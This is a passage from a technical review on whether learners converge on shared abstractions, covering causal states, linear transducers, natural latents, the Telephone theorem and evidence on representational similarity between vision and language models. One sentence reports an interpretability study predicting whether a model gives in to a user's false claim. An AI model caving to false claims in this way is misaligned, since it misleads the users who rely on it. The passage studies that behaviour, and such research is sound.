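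They then measured how well the current 128 numbers predict the next 128. The R² was between 0.91 and 0.98 across the four combinations of model and text. Alternatives included the raw activations and a standard statistical compression of them, and the best alternative in each case scored between 0.57 and 0.79.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu interpret this as showing that their description is more nearly closed than the alternatives. They reason that the full activations would predict the next macro-state perfectly, so any error must come from information that the description leaves out. But this reasoning holds only if the text so far determines the next token. If the model samples tokens from its predicted probabilities, or processes a story that someone else wrote, part of the error is unavoidable.

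The high scores still limit the possible closure gap, because even the full activations could explain at most another 2% to 9% of the variation. But the alternatives aren't necessarily less closed just because their scores are low. For example, a feature that records a coin toss has an R² of zero but no closure gap.

Trivial features can also score high. For example, a feature that recorded only which document the model was reading would predict itself perfectly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu partly address this by testing features that another method had trained to change slowly. These scored no better than the standard compression. It would also help to compare against a predictor that repeats the present value.

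Ustaomeroglu and Qu's score is a useful substitute for the closure gap, but estimating the gap itself would also require the second predictor described earlier, trained on all the activations. No one seems to have measured the gap in bits for a large language model's features yet.

Even a small gap wouldn't show that the model relies on the description. Dai and colleagues gave sequences from four-state hidden Markov models to 12 existing language models, without training them further. The models' predictions generally approached the optimum as the sequences got longer, but no single algorithm matched their behaviour in every case. Some of the relevant information was readable in early layers even though later layers did not use it.

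Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether changing their macro-states affects the model's behaviour. They steered GPT-OSS-20B towards a cluster of macro-states associated with resolving ambiguities, and the expected behaviour appeared for 30 of 33 prompts. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many rarely active features, produced it for 20 of them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's macro-states were less useful for a task they weren't trained for, which was predicting early in a response whether the model would give in to a user's false claim. The original macro-states predicted this better than chance, but adding a training signal for that behaviour improved the predictions considerably.

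## Whether learners that predict the same process must share a model

Most of the experiments above looked inside one network at a time. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns agreement between learners, and causal-state theory seems to supply a short argument for it:

1. The learners observe the same process.
2. Each predicts it as well as its observations allow.
3. Each keeps only the information that prediction needs.
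4. Only one model predicts this well while keeping so little.

The learners therefore have the same model, apart from the names of its states. The argument is valid, so the conclusion is true if the premises are. The premise that the smallest model is unique is mathematical, and whether it is true depends on what counts as a model. The other premises are about the learners, and real learners seldom satisfy them exactly.

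### The same world through different sensors

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, describe a robot with a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has about 6 billion possible orders, but most of the differences between them never affect what this robot sees. Rosas and colleagues say that it needs to remember only how many red and how many black cards have appeared since the last shuffle. (That is enough until the robot has gone through the whole deck. Then the first card comes round again, and the robot can predict its colour only by remembering the order.)

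A second robot that could also read the numbers would need to remember much more. The two robots handle the same deck but observe different processes, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

In this case, the colour robot's model is at least a coarser version of the other robot's, but that isn't guaranteed. In the gas of two molecules, a learner that sees both positions needs four causal states, while one that sees only whether the left chamber is empty needs infinitely many. Merging four states can't produce infinitely many. Merging the infinitely many can't produce the four either, because the length of an occupied stretch doesn't reveal where each molecule is. So neither model is a coarser version of the other, even though both learners predict what they see optimally. The first premise is safe only if each learner's observations translate one-to-one into the other's, as Huh and colleagues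 assume in their mathematical argument.

For the theorems below, two learners that act count as predicting the same process only if they also agree about the results of every possible series of actions, including those neither has tried. A learner that always gives Barnett and Crutchfield's device the same input can predict it perfectly without the memory it would need for other inputs.

### Different goals

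The second premise requires a learner to predict everything it will observe, but a learner with a goal may need to predict only part of it. For example, suppose two learners observe the repeating cycle 0, 0, 1, 1. One has to predict the next symbol, and the other has to predict whether the next two symbols match. Each can do its task perfectly by working out one bit from the history. Each of the four combinations of these bits occurs once per cycle, so one learner's bit gives no information about the other's.

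The example depends on the tasks being narrow. If both learners had to name the next two symbols, each would need both bits. The more tasks a system must perform, the fewer representations can serve them all, and Cifuentes lists this effect among the main explanations researchers have offered for convergence. A language model that has to predict every kind of text is more constrained in this way than a classifier with ten labels.

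### Spare capacity

The theory of prediction doesn't require a learner to forget what it doesn't need. Rosas and colleagues point out that the entire history of actions and observations can serve as the state of a model. They compare this model to Funes, the character in a Borges story who remembers everything. A transformer is similar in that it can access all the text in its context at every step.

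One of their theorems lets us weaken the third premise. A model is predictive if its present state contains no information about the future beyond what is in the history of actions and observations. This is always true of the internal state of a learner that has only its observations to go on. The theorem shows that merging all the states that give the same forecasts turns any predictive model into the epsilon-transducer, the version of the epsilon-machine for processes with inputs. Optimal learners with spare capacity can therefore have different models, but merging states in this way reduces them all to the same one.

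The theorem shows what merging would produce, but a learner may have no reason to merge anything. Rosas and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the beliefs of any optimal predictive agent must eventually reach the epsilon-transducer as the agent refines them. Funes's model also reduces to the epsilon-transducer, so two learners could satisfy the theorem by storing the same raw record without understanding it. For the shared model to be interesting, it would have to be easy to read out of each trained network, for example with a linear probe, and harder to read out of an untrained one.

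### One process, two machines

A learner's internal state is predictive, but the learner may compute its forecasts from a model of hidden causes, as the ideal observer of Mess3 does. Such a model is a transducer whose states can contain information that no observer has yet. The fourth premise is false for transducers in general.

Cifuentes proves this with a simple process. A machine has two buttons, left and right. After the first press, it always displays "ready". After the second, it displays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then repeats that digit forever, whichever buttons the user presses.

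One way to build the machine uses three states. While it displays "ready", it moves at random into a state that always displays 0 or one that always displays 1. Another way has it draw two random bits, one for each button. The second press determines which bit it displays and repeats.

No user could tell these machines apart, but their states differ. If the second machine has drawn 0 for the left button and 1 for the right, it is in a state that would display 0 after one button and 1 after the other. The first machine has no such state. Merging the second machine's equivalent states reduces it from seven states to five, and no further merging is possible. It can't be reduced to the three-state machine because it also stores what the user would have seen after pressing the other button, which nobody can check.

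Rosas and colleagues explain that merging gets stuck because it removes a state only if another state behaves identically. The redundancy in the two-bit machine is different, because an equal mixture of "left 0, right 1" and "left 1, right 0" behaves exactly like an equal mixture of "always 0" and "always 1", although no two of these four states behave alike. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest transducer for a process.

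### Linear models and negative probabilities

A linear transducer can remove this kind of redundancy. Its state is a list of numbers, or vector, instead of one item from a set. It starts from a vector ξ, and each combination of an action and an observation has a matrix M that updates the vector. A fixed weighted sum, λ, then gives the probability of everything observed so far:

P(observations 1 to n, given the actions) = λ Mₙ … M₂ M₁ ξ.

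Any transducer with finitely many states can be written in this form, with one dimension per state. The smallest number of dimensions a linear model can have is the rank of a table with a row for every history and a column for every continuation. Each entry is the probability of observing that history followed by that continuation, given the actions. The rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums produce all the others. Cifuentes notes that all linear models of this minimum size are the same up to an invertible change of coordinates.

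For the machine with two buttons, the row for "ready" is the sum of the rows for "ready, 0" and "ready, 1". The rank is therefore three. The epsilon-transducer needs a fourth state for an observer who has seen "ready" and doesn't yet know the digit:

| Kind of model | Size for the machine with two buttons | Do all models of this kind reduce to one? |
|---|---|---|
| Any transducer | 3 states, or 5 that can't be merged further | No |
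| Linear | 3 dimensions | Yes, up to a change of coordinates |
| Predictive | 4 states | Yes, to the epsilon-transducer |

The difference in size can be much larger. The simple nondeterministic source has infinitely many causal states, but they all lie on a line between its two hidden states, so a linear model needs only two dimensions.

The numbers in a linear model may not be probabilities. They can add up to one while some are negative, as if the system had a −20% chance of being in a certain state. The forecasts are still correct, but nobody can simulate the model by drawing a state at random. Rosas and colleagues therefore regard such models as efficient but very hard to interpret.

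Networks do seem to learn quantum representations of some processes. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks to predict the next symbol of a process that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it, and three numbers describe the qubit's state. A linear map (plus a constant) recovered these states from the activations of both transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. The same kind of map fitted to untrained networks gave large errors, so training had produced the structure.

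Cifuentes wrote in 2026 that no experiment had yet found linear transducers inside modern networks, but the models in this experiment are linear transducers without actions. The experiment is also direct evidence of a shared model, since the two network designs arrived at the same geometry. It doesn't rule out that either kind of network also keeps other information.

### Learners that nearly agree

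Real learners see different data and stop training before their predictions are perfect, so the argument is useful only if learners that predict almost equally well have almost the same model.

For transducers in general, learners that predict the same process need not share a model. In the approximate reductions described earlier, each state of one model corresponds to a state of another, and the error is the largest difference between their one-step probabilities. Cifuentes shows that if both versions of the two-button machine must reduce to one model that reproduces the process exactly, the error for at least one of them is 1, the maximum. If the common model can be any transducer, that error is still at least 1/2. A state that displays 0 half the time has an error of 1/2 when it replaces both a state that always displays 0 and a state that always displays 1.

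Linear models have a better guarantee. Suppose the rank is finite and two processes never differ by more than ε in the probability of any event. Cifuentes proves that, for small enough ε, the smallest linear model of one process reduces to that of the other with an error of at most 2Γε. Γ depends only on the reference process, so halving ε halves the bound.

But Γ can be large. Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it forever. If one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, the simplest calculation gives a Γ of about 15. If the rates are 60% and 40%, Γ rises to about 226, because it is harder to tell from a short run of tosses which coin was picked. With ε = 0.001, the error bound is 0.03 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. The theorem also covers only the smallest linear models. Cifuentes finds no uniform bound for larger ones with the same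 error measure, and networks usually have far more dimensions than they need.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a similar question for the output layer of a network. Many classifiers and language models assign a vector to the input and to each possible answer, and give higher probability to answers whose vectors point the same way as the input's. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their input vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided the vectors of one of the networks span the whole space. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this need not hold when the probabilities are only close.

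Their construction rearranges the answer vectors, as in this small example in a plane. One network puts "cat" opposite "car" and "dog" opposite "truck", while another puts "cat" opposite "dog" and "car" opposite "truck". Each picture's vector has length 1 and points towards the right answer. If the answer vectors have length 10, both networks give the right answer a probability of 99.99%, and their predictions differ by less than 0.001 bits per picture. Yet no linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite points opposite.

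This doesn't contradict the theorem about linear transducers. In those models, probabilities are weighted sums of the vector's entries. Here the vectors determine the logarithms of probabilities, so changing a wrong answer's probability from one in 20,000 to one in 500 million requires a large change in the vectors but hardly affects the forecast. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance, based on these logarithms, for which close predictions do guarantee similar representations. They also found image classifiers that performed about equally well but had quite different representations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

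### Rare histories

Causal states are even more sensitive to small disagreements. Cifuentes compares a series of fair coin tosses with a machine that behaves the same way unless its first n outputs are all 0, after which it outputs only 0. The probabilities of any event under the two processes differ by at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a million for n = 20.

The fair coin has one causal state, while the machine has 22 because an observer has to count the opening zeros and remember whether the machine has jammed. Any approximate reduction from the machine to the coin has to match the jammed state, which always gives 0, with a state that gives 0 half the time, so the error is at least 1/2 however large n is. If both reduce to some third model, the error is at least 1/4.

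The theorem about linear models covers this pair and gives a tiny error, partly because a linear transducer represents a history with a vector that shrinks in proportion to the history's probability. Whatever happens after a one-in-a-million history can therefore add only about a millionth to the error. But a network processing that history has to represent what comes next without scaling it down. Two learners could therefore satisfy the theorem and still make completely different predictions once the machine had jammed.

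Cifuentes restores stability for causal states by using a stricter comparison, which measures how much two learners disagree after every possible history, however rare. Let Δ be the smallest difference between the forecasts of any two causal states of the reference process. If the disagreement is always less than Δ/2, and the learners agree about which histories are possible, then one epsilon-transducer reduces to the other with an error no larger than the disagreement.

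To prove this, suppose one learner gives two histories the same forecast. The other learner's forecasts for those histories are each within ε of that forecast, so they are at most 2ε apart. If 2ε is less than Δ, the two histories can't belong to different causal states.

For example, a chain with three states might stay in its current state with probability 1/2 and move to each of the other states with probability 1/4, displaying the name of its state before each move. One learner believes that all three starting states are equally likely, while another gives them probabilities of 1/3 + ε, 1/3 − ε and 1/3. Their predictions differ by ε before the first symbol and are identical afterwards, because the first symbol reveals the state.

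The first learner's model has four causal states, one for the start and one for each symbol just seen. The forecasts after two different symbols are 1/4 apart in total variation. The starting forecast, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is only 1/6 from the forecast after any symbol, such as (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). So Δ is 1/6, and the theorem guarantees a match whenever ε is below 1/12.

That threshold is stricter than this example requires. The four states still match for larger values of ε, because the second learner's starting forecast always gives the third symbol a probability of 1/3, which no other causal state does. The theorem also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because it compares forecasts of unlimited length. If one learner's model had the chain staying put with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, a long enough sequence would almost certainly show which learner was right. The distance between their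 forecasts would then be 1, and the theorem wouldn't apply, even though their states obviously correspond. The proof would still work for forecasts of a fixed length, as long as that length was enough to distinguish all the causal states, which takes only one symbol in this example.

The condition about rare histories is harder to relax. Cifuentes suggests allowing a match to fail completely on a small set of states. The coin and the jamming machine would then count as nearly the same. This is reasonable for judging average performance, but it ignores the cases that matter most when testing whether an AI system shares human concepts in unfamiliar situations.

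### What a change of coordinates leaves open

Even where the smallest linear model is unique, two learners that have it may not share any individual feature. One learner may have units for two probabilities while the other has units for their sum and difference, like the mixed variables in the section on approximate lumpability. Each learner's numbers are weighted sums of the other's, so the learners are linearly translatable. To find one of the first learner's features in the second, an engineer would have to run both on the same inputs and fit the translation.

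A change of coordinates can also stretch some directions and shrink others. If the second learner multiplied the difference by 1,000, it would dominate distances between activations, and the nearest neighbours of an input could change. A feature that is prominent in one learner could be almost invisible in the other. However, points on a line stay on a line, in the same proportions, so if one learner represents "ready" halfway between "always 0" and "always 1", the other does too.

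Rates of change also remain the same, and they sometimes identify individual features. In the first three-state chain of the section on exact lumpability, the gap between a state's forecast probability and its long-run value shrinks faster for c than for b. For each of these two rates, the smallest linear model of the chain has only one weighted sum, up to scale, that shrinks at that rate, whatever coordinates the model uses. Two learners with different units could therefore find the same two features from the dynamics, and these features correspond to the chain's two nontrivial lumpable partitions.

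Features can be told apart by how fast they shrink only when their rates differ. In Mess3, both gaps shrink by a factor of 0.85, so every weighted sum of them does too, and the dynamics don't determine a particular pair of features. Chains that aren't lumpable also have weighted sums that shrink by a fixed factor, so finding one doesn't show that a coarse description is closed.

All these theorems about transducers compare one transducer with another. They apply to neural networks only if networks contain transducers of the right kind. Cifuentes assumes this but doesn't prove it. The experiments on belief states support the assumption for small artificial processes, but nobody has established it for a large language model.

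Cifuentes derives the testable prediction that a linear map should translate between the internal representations of models trained on similar data. A successful translation would be weak evidence by itself, because two networks that only recorded recent symbols could also pass. Researchers would need to show that the translation works better for trained networks than for untrained ones, and that it still works after histories that were rare in training.

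## Natural latents compared with dynamical closure

The transducer theorems concern learners that agree about everything they could observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) requires agreement about only two parts of the world. It asks when a learner can be sure that another learner's model contains a concept from its own. The paper's definitions don't involve time, so it isn't obvious how a concept that meets them relates to one that is dynamically closed.

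A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A latent Λ mediates between two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if they are independent given Λ. For example, early rolls of a die help predict later ones only by revealing the die's bias, so someone who knows the bias can ignore the early rolls.

Λ is redundant if X₁ alone and X₂ alone are each enough to determine it. The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense, because almost any small patch of a photograph of its frame shows it.

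A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be determined from any region of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region.

### When one learner's concept is a function of another's

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, divide the world into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probabilities for them. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but they may disagree about anything else. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

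If Alice's latent is natural, then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so they share it. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must determine Alice's.

For the converse, Bob could use a copy of X₁ as his latent. A copy always mediates, because once X₁ is known, learning X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also copy X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well.

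The result also holds approximately. If M is Bob's latent, then

H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂).

To see why, suppose Bob knows M and then looks at X₂. He now has at most H(Λ | X₂) bits of uncertainty about Λ, so before looking he had at most that plus what he learned about Λ from X₂. He can learn about Λ from X₂ only by learning about X₁, except for at most the H(Λ | X₁) bits that X₁ doesn't determine. If he learns at most ε_med bits about X₁, and H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are each at most ε_red, this gives Wentworth and Lorell's bound of ε_med + 2ε_red.

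They illustrate the bound with two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let Λ be whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually has the same majority, so seeing that batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the bound implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and the actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

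### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The assumption of shared predictions is harder to relax than the other conditions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are random strings of 10,000 bits. Alice believes they are independent, so her natural latent is empty. Bob believes there is a 0.001 chance that the second string is a copy of the first. The two learners' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. But Bob has a latent that records the whole string if the two strings match and is blank otherwise. This latent satisfies both conditions to within about 0.01 bits and contains 10 bits on average, none of which Alice's latent provides.

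The theorem also doesn't show that Bob has Alice's concept in a usable form. His latent could be a raw copy of X₁, like Funes's complete memory. Erik and colleagues add that information theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. If Bob stores a scrambled version of Alice's latent, his version may determine hers even though nobody could feasibly unscramble it. The linear translations in the previous section are much more useful to an engineer.

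Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, not a theorem. Compression can also be difficult. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that even calculating how small a mediator can be is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every pair of variables.

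### Shared but not closed, and closed but not shared

Suppose two sensors display the same bit, b. A separate device holds the result of a fair coin toss, c. At the next tick, both sensors display c and the device tosses again. This is the coin machine from the section on exact lumpability, with a second display.

The bit b is a natural latent of the two sensors because either sensor reveals it, and someone who knows it learns nothing more from them. But b isn't closed, because its past values don't help predict the next one, even though anyone who can see the device knows the next value for certain. The closure gap is 1 bit, the largest possible.

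We can add a lamp in another room that changes state with probability 0.1 at each tick, independently of the sensors and the device. The lamp is closed, and not trivially, since its present state gives 0.53 bits of information about its next state. But nothing outside that room provides information about the lamp's state, so the state isn't redundant between the lamp and any other part of the system and isn't a natural latent.

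Neither property implies the other. Observers in different places can each detect a natural latent, which makes it useful for communication, but forecasting it may require information about other variables. A closed description can be forecast from its own past but may be observable from only one place.

Exact natural latents are as fragile as exact lumpability. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes a measure that Gács and Körner introduced in 1973, the entropy of the most informative variable that two observers can each compute exactly from their own data. This measure is 1 bit for the two sensors. If the second sensor misreads b 1% of the time, the measure drops to zero, although the sensors still share 0.92 bits of information.

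The first sensor's reading is still a good approximate natural latent, because the second sensor leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. But approximate natural latents can also be trivial. Alfred Harwood points out that a constant always satisfies the redundancy condition and a copy of one part always satisfies the mediation condition, so every pair of variables has a latent whose error is at most the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁). A low error is therefore unremarkable if the parts are almost independent, as is a zero lumping gap for a constant description.

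Continuous quantities cause a further difficulty. A coin's bias, for example, doesn't satisfy the strict redundancy condition, because no finite number of tosses determines it exactly. A looser condition requires only that, once one batch of tosses is known, a second batch adds little information about the bias. As two equal batches grow, the information the second adds approaches about half a bit rather than zero, because doubling the data always halves the variance of the estimate. With 1,000 tosses in each batch, one batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, so the extra half bit is small but not negligible.

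Lorell reports in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) that Jeremy Gillen and Harwood found an error in an earlier attempt to connect the two conditions. A computer-checked proof of a connection followed in August 2026. It shows that if a latent approximately satisfies mediation and the looser condition, some function of the data approximately satisfies mediation and the strict condition, with a total error at most a constant multiple of the original error. The first proven constant was 1,771, which is too large to be much help in practice.

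The looser condition is easier to test. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching datasets for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

### When the parts are moments in time

The parts can also be states of one system at different times. Let X₁ be the system's full state now and X₂ its full state T ticks later. Redundancy then means that Λ can be determined from either state alone, so the information has to last. Mediation means that, given Λ, the earlier state provides no further information about the later one.

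Mediation between successive ticks is a stricter requirement than closure. For a Markov chain, a coarse-graining is closed (has a zero lumping gap) if, once the current coarse state is known, the current detailed state adds no information about the next coarse state. It mediates exactly only if the current detailed state also adds no information about the next detailed state, so exact mediation implies closure.

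A quantity can be closed without being a natural latent. In the two-molecule gas, the number of molecules on the left is closed, but knowing which molecule is on the left helps to predict which will be there next, so the mediation error is 0.25 bits. The number also changes at random, so the next state leaves 1.25 of its 1.5 bits uncertain. Closure allows a quantity to change unpredictably as long as the details wouldn't help to predict the change, but a natural latent between two moments has to be recoverable from the later state.

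A conserved quantity can be both dynamically closed and a natural latent. The number of molecules in a sealed box never changes, so its present value predicts its future perfectly, and it can be determined from the state of the box at any moment. It is a natural latent between two moments if, once the number is known, the first state gives no further information about the second. If energy is also conserved, each quantity is still closed by itself, but the two states are independent only when both quantities are known. Erik and colleagues noted in 2023 that the theory picked out all the shared information at once and didn't divide it into separate concepts.

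Most useful quantities are only approximately conserved. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever part of a system's state almost certainly survives for T ticks while the rest is forgotten. The room in the two-room house is an example. Taking Λ to be the room at the first moment gives these errors:

| Ticks between the moments | Mediation error (bits) | Uncertainty about the first room, given the later state (bits) |
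|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.90 |

The walker's earlier position within the room almost immediately stops predicting its later one, so the room is a good natural latent between neighbouring ticks. Over 100 ticks it is a poor one, because the walker has a nearly one in three chance of ending up in the other room. The redundancy condition detects this but the lumping gap alone doesn't, so the condition is worth adding to a closure test when looking for lasting features.

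### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth had already connected abstraction with conserved quantities in a 2021 post, *The Telephone Theorem*. In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message along a line, and by the end only the information that nearly everyone passed on correctly remains, such as the length of the message. Wentworth applies the same idea to the physical world, where information about a toaster's temperature, for instance, reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air.

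Suppose the layers form a Markov chain M₀, M₁, M₂, … No layer has more information about M₀ than the one before it. The amount can't fall below zero, so it levels off. If two neighbouring layers have exactly the same amount of information about M₀, then some function of the first equals some function of the second, and this shared value carries all the information they have about M₀. Wentworth concludes that only such equality constraints can carry information over long distances. If the layers are snapshots of a box of gas, the conserved values include the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

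The function is the set of probabilities for M₀ given the present layer. It therefore groups states that give the same probabilities for M₀, much as causal states group pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. In 2021 Adam Shai, who later led the first belief-state experiments on transformers, suggested that Wentworth look at Crutchfield's work on causal states. Wentworth preferred networks of cause and effect because they represent which things are near each other in space, whereas a general dynamical system has a built-in order only in time.

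The theorem is easy to overinterpret, because the constraint may never hold exactly at any finite step. Wentworth gives the example of someone who cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, then cuts two to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error each time. No string matches its predecessor exactly, but the average length changes less at each step because the errors average out over more strings, so some information about the original length is never lost.

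An appendix to the critique by Erik and colleagues, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, adds that the theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is small. If a system never loses information, the theorem still holds, but the "summary" is as detailed as the original.

The limit can also discard too much. In the two-room house, the starting state contains 2 bits. The state one tick later carries 0.96 bits of information about it, the state after ten ticks 0.73, and the state after a hundred 0.10. The information eventually falls to zero, so the theorem doesn't identify the room as an abstraction. Erik and colleagues make the same point about a gear, whose rotation matters across a workshop but not in another galaxy. The appendix suggests looking for plateaus, where information drops quickly and then stays nearly constant for a while. The house has one, because about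 half the information disappears in the first tick and the rest fades over a few hundred.

### Does physics choose the parts?

Whether something is a natural latent depends on how the world is divided into parts. Erik and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are always both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals which side both are on, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the distance doesn't reveal the side.

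The same thing happens with the two sensors if an observer records the first sensor's reading and whether the second sensor agrees with it. These two variables determine both readings, but the agreement variable is always "yes", so b is no longer a natural latent. Whether b is closed doesn't depend on how the observer writes down the system's state, because closure is defined in terms of the whole state rather than its parts.

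Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions. Things mostly affect what is near them, and an organism's senses don't normally deliver a mixture of the states of five distant places. He argued that it does no harm if people describe each place in different ways, because this doesn't change what information the place contains. Erik wasn't convinced, because physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is a reasonable description but not a local one.

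Wentworth's reply works well for the sensors, because they are in different places and nobody can find out whether they agree without a signal from both. It works less well for the size of the parts. Locality doesn't forbid an observer from treating both sensors as a single part, in which case b is no longer shared between parts. A reasonable test would be to vary the size and boundaries of the parts and check whether the latent still qualifies. The rotation speed of a gear should pass, since an observer can determine it from patches of many sizes.

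Locality is least helpful inside a neural network. The numbers in a transformer's residual stream have no positions in space, and a researcher could replace them with mixtures of one another without losing information. Dividing them into two groups and looking for a natural latent could therefore give a different answer for each set of mixtures. It would be safer to take the parts from the data, such as two distant passages of the same document or two frames of a video, and then check whether the network's features track what those parts share.

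## Measured similarity between networks and the case against a single set of abstractions

The theorems so far give conditions under which learners must agree. Researchers usually measure how far real networks agree by checking whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar.

### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. Using the same photographs of places for every model, they found each photograph's nearest neighbours, the other photographs that a model represented most similarly. The score for two models is the average share of these neighbours that they have in common. Models that could solve many visual tasks scored higher with one another than weaker models did.

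They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. With ten neighbours per item, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher. The highest score, the 0.16 mentioned at the start, means that the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. In another dataset, more detailed captions gave higher scores. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement hidden by noise or a real difference between the models.

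### Corrections for chance, scale and noise

Another common score, CKA (centred kernel alignment), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. For two single features, it is the square of their correlation. Unrelated networks can have a high CKA by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which two unrelated networks that each spread 1,024 inputs over about 300 directions would have a CKA of about 0.3. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

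*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures many times and repeating the whole calculation each time, including the choice of layers. It counts only agreement above what shuffling usually produces. With this correction, across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

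Unlike the neighbour score, CKA covers distant inputs and depends on the size of the similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these two differences by comparing minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. Tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did. You, Jang and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link if the two models disagreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement cut the credit to 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. When a 1% disagreement cut the credit by about as much, less than 6% of either score remained. The trend towards greater agreement in more capable models also flattened.

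The trees are weaker evidence of large-scale agreement than they seem, because their overlap mostly reflects what the neighbour score already measures. Shi and colleagues point out that every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and they found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones.

Shi and colleagues also question the correction to CKA. The chance level for the best pair of layers can grow faster with model size than the score itself, so subtracting it can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although this family had only three sizes. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. Whether distances converge is therefore still unclear.

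The most serious challenge comes from using more pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) expanded the pool from which nearest neighbours are drawn from 1,024 items to 15 million. With ten neighbours, the similarity score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small pool, the nearest match to a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make.

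Part of this fall comes from the measure, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger pool. When Koepke and colleagues used 1% of the pool as neighbours instead, the score stayed stable. But the measure alone can't explain why some pairs lose so much more than others. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the pool 64-fold cut the typical score between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085. The same increase would cut the score by a little over half at the typical rate for pairs of vision models, and would hardly lower it for language models that differed only in their random seed.

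Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. Agreement with vision models levels off on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continues on two older benchmarks of language prediction and common sense.

Noise in the captions, by contrast, makes agreement look weaker than it is. One caption describes only part of a scene, and another person would mention different things. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions of each scene to estimate how much of a language model's representation depends on the particular wording. For eleven language models, CKA with a vision model was between 0.27 and 0.52 with one caption per photograph, and between 0.64 and 0.67 after correcting for this dependence. For video clips, the correction raised CKA from 0.10–0.27 to 0.44–0.56. Kutlu also used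 two captions per clip to predict the effect of averaging up to 18, with an average error of at most 0.004.

This is compatible with weak agreement about fine details, because CKA depends mostly on broad differences, such as those between categories. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Koepke and colleagues found that CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its level between vision models. For a measure that ranks every pair of pictures by similarity, the figure was only 51–58%. Longer captions increased similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words.

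### Translating without paired examples

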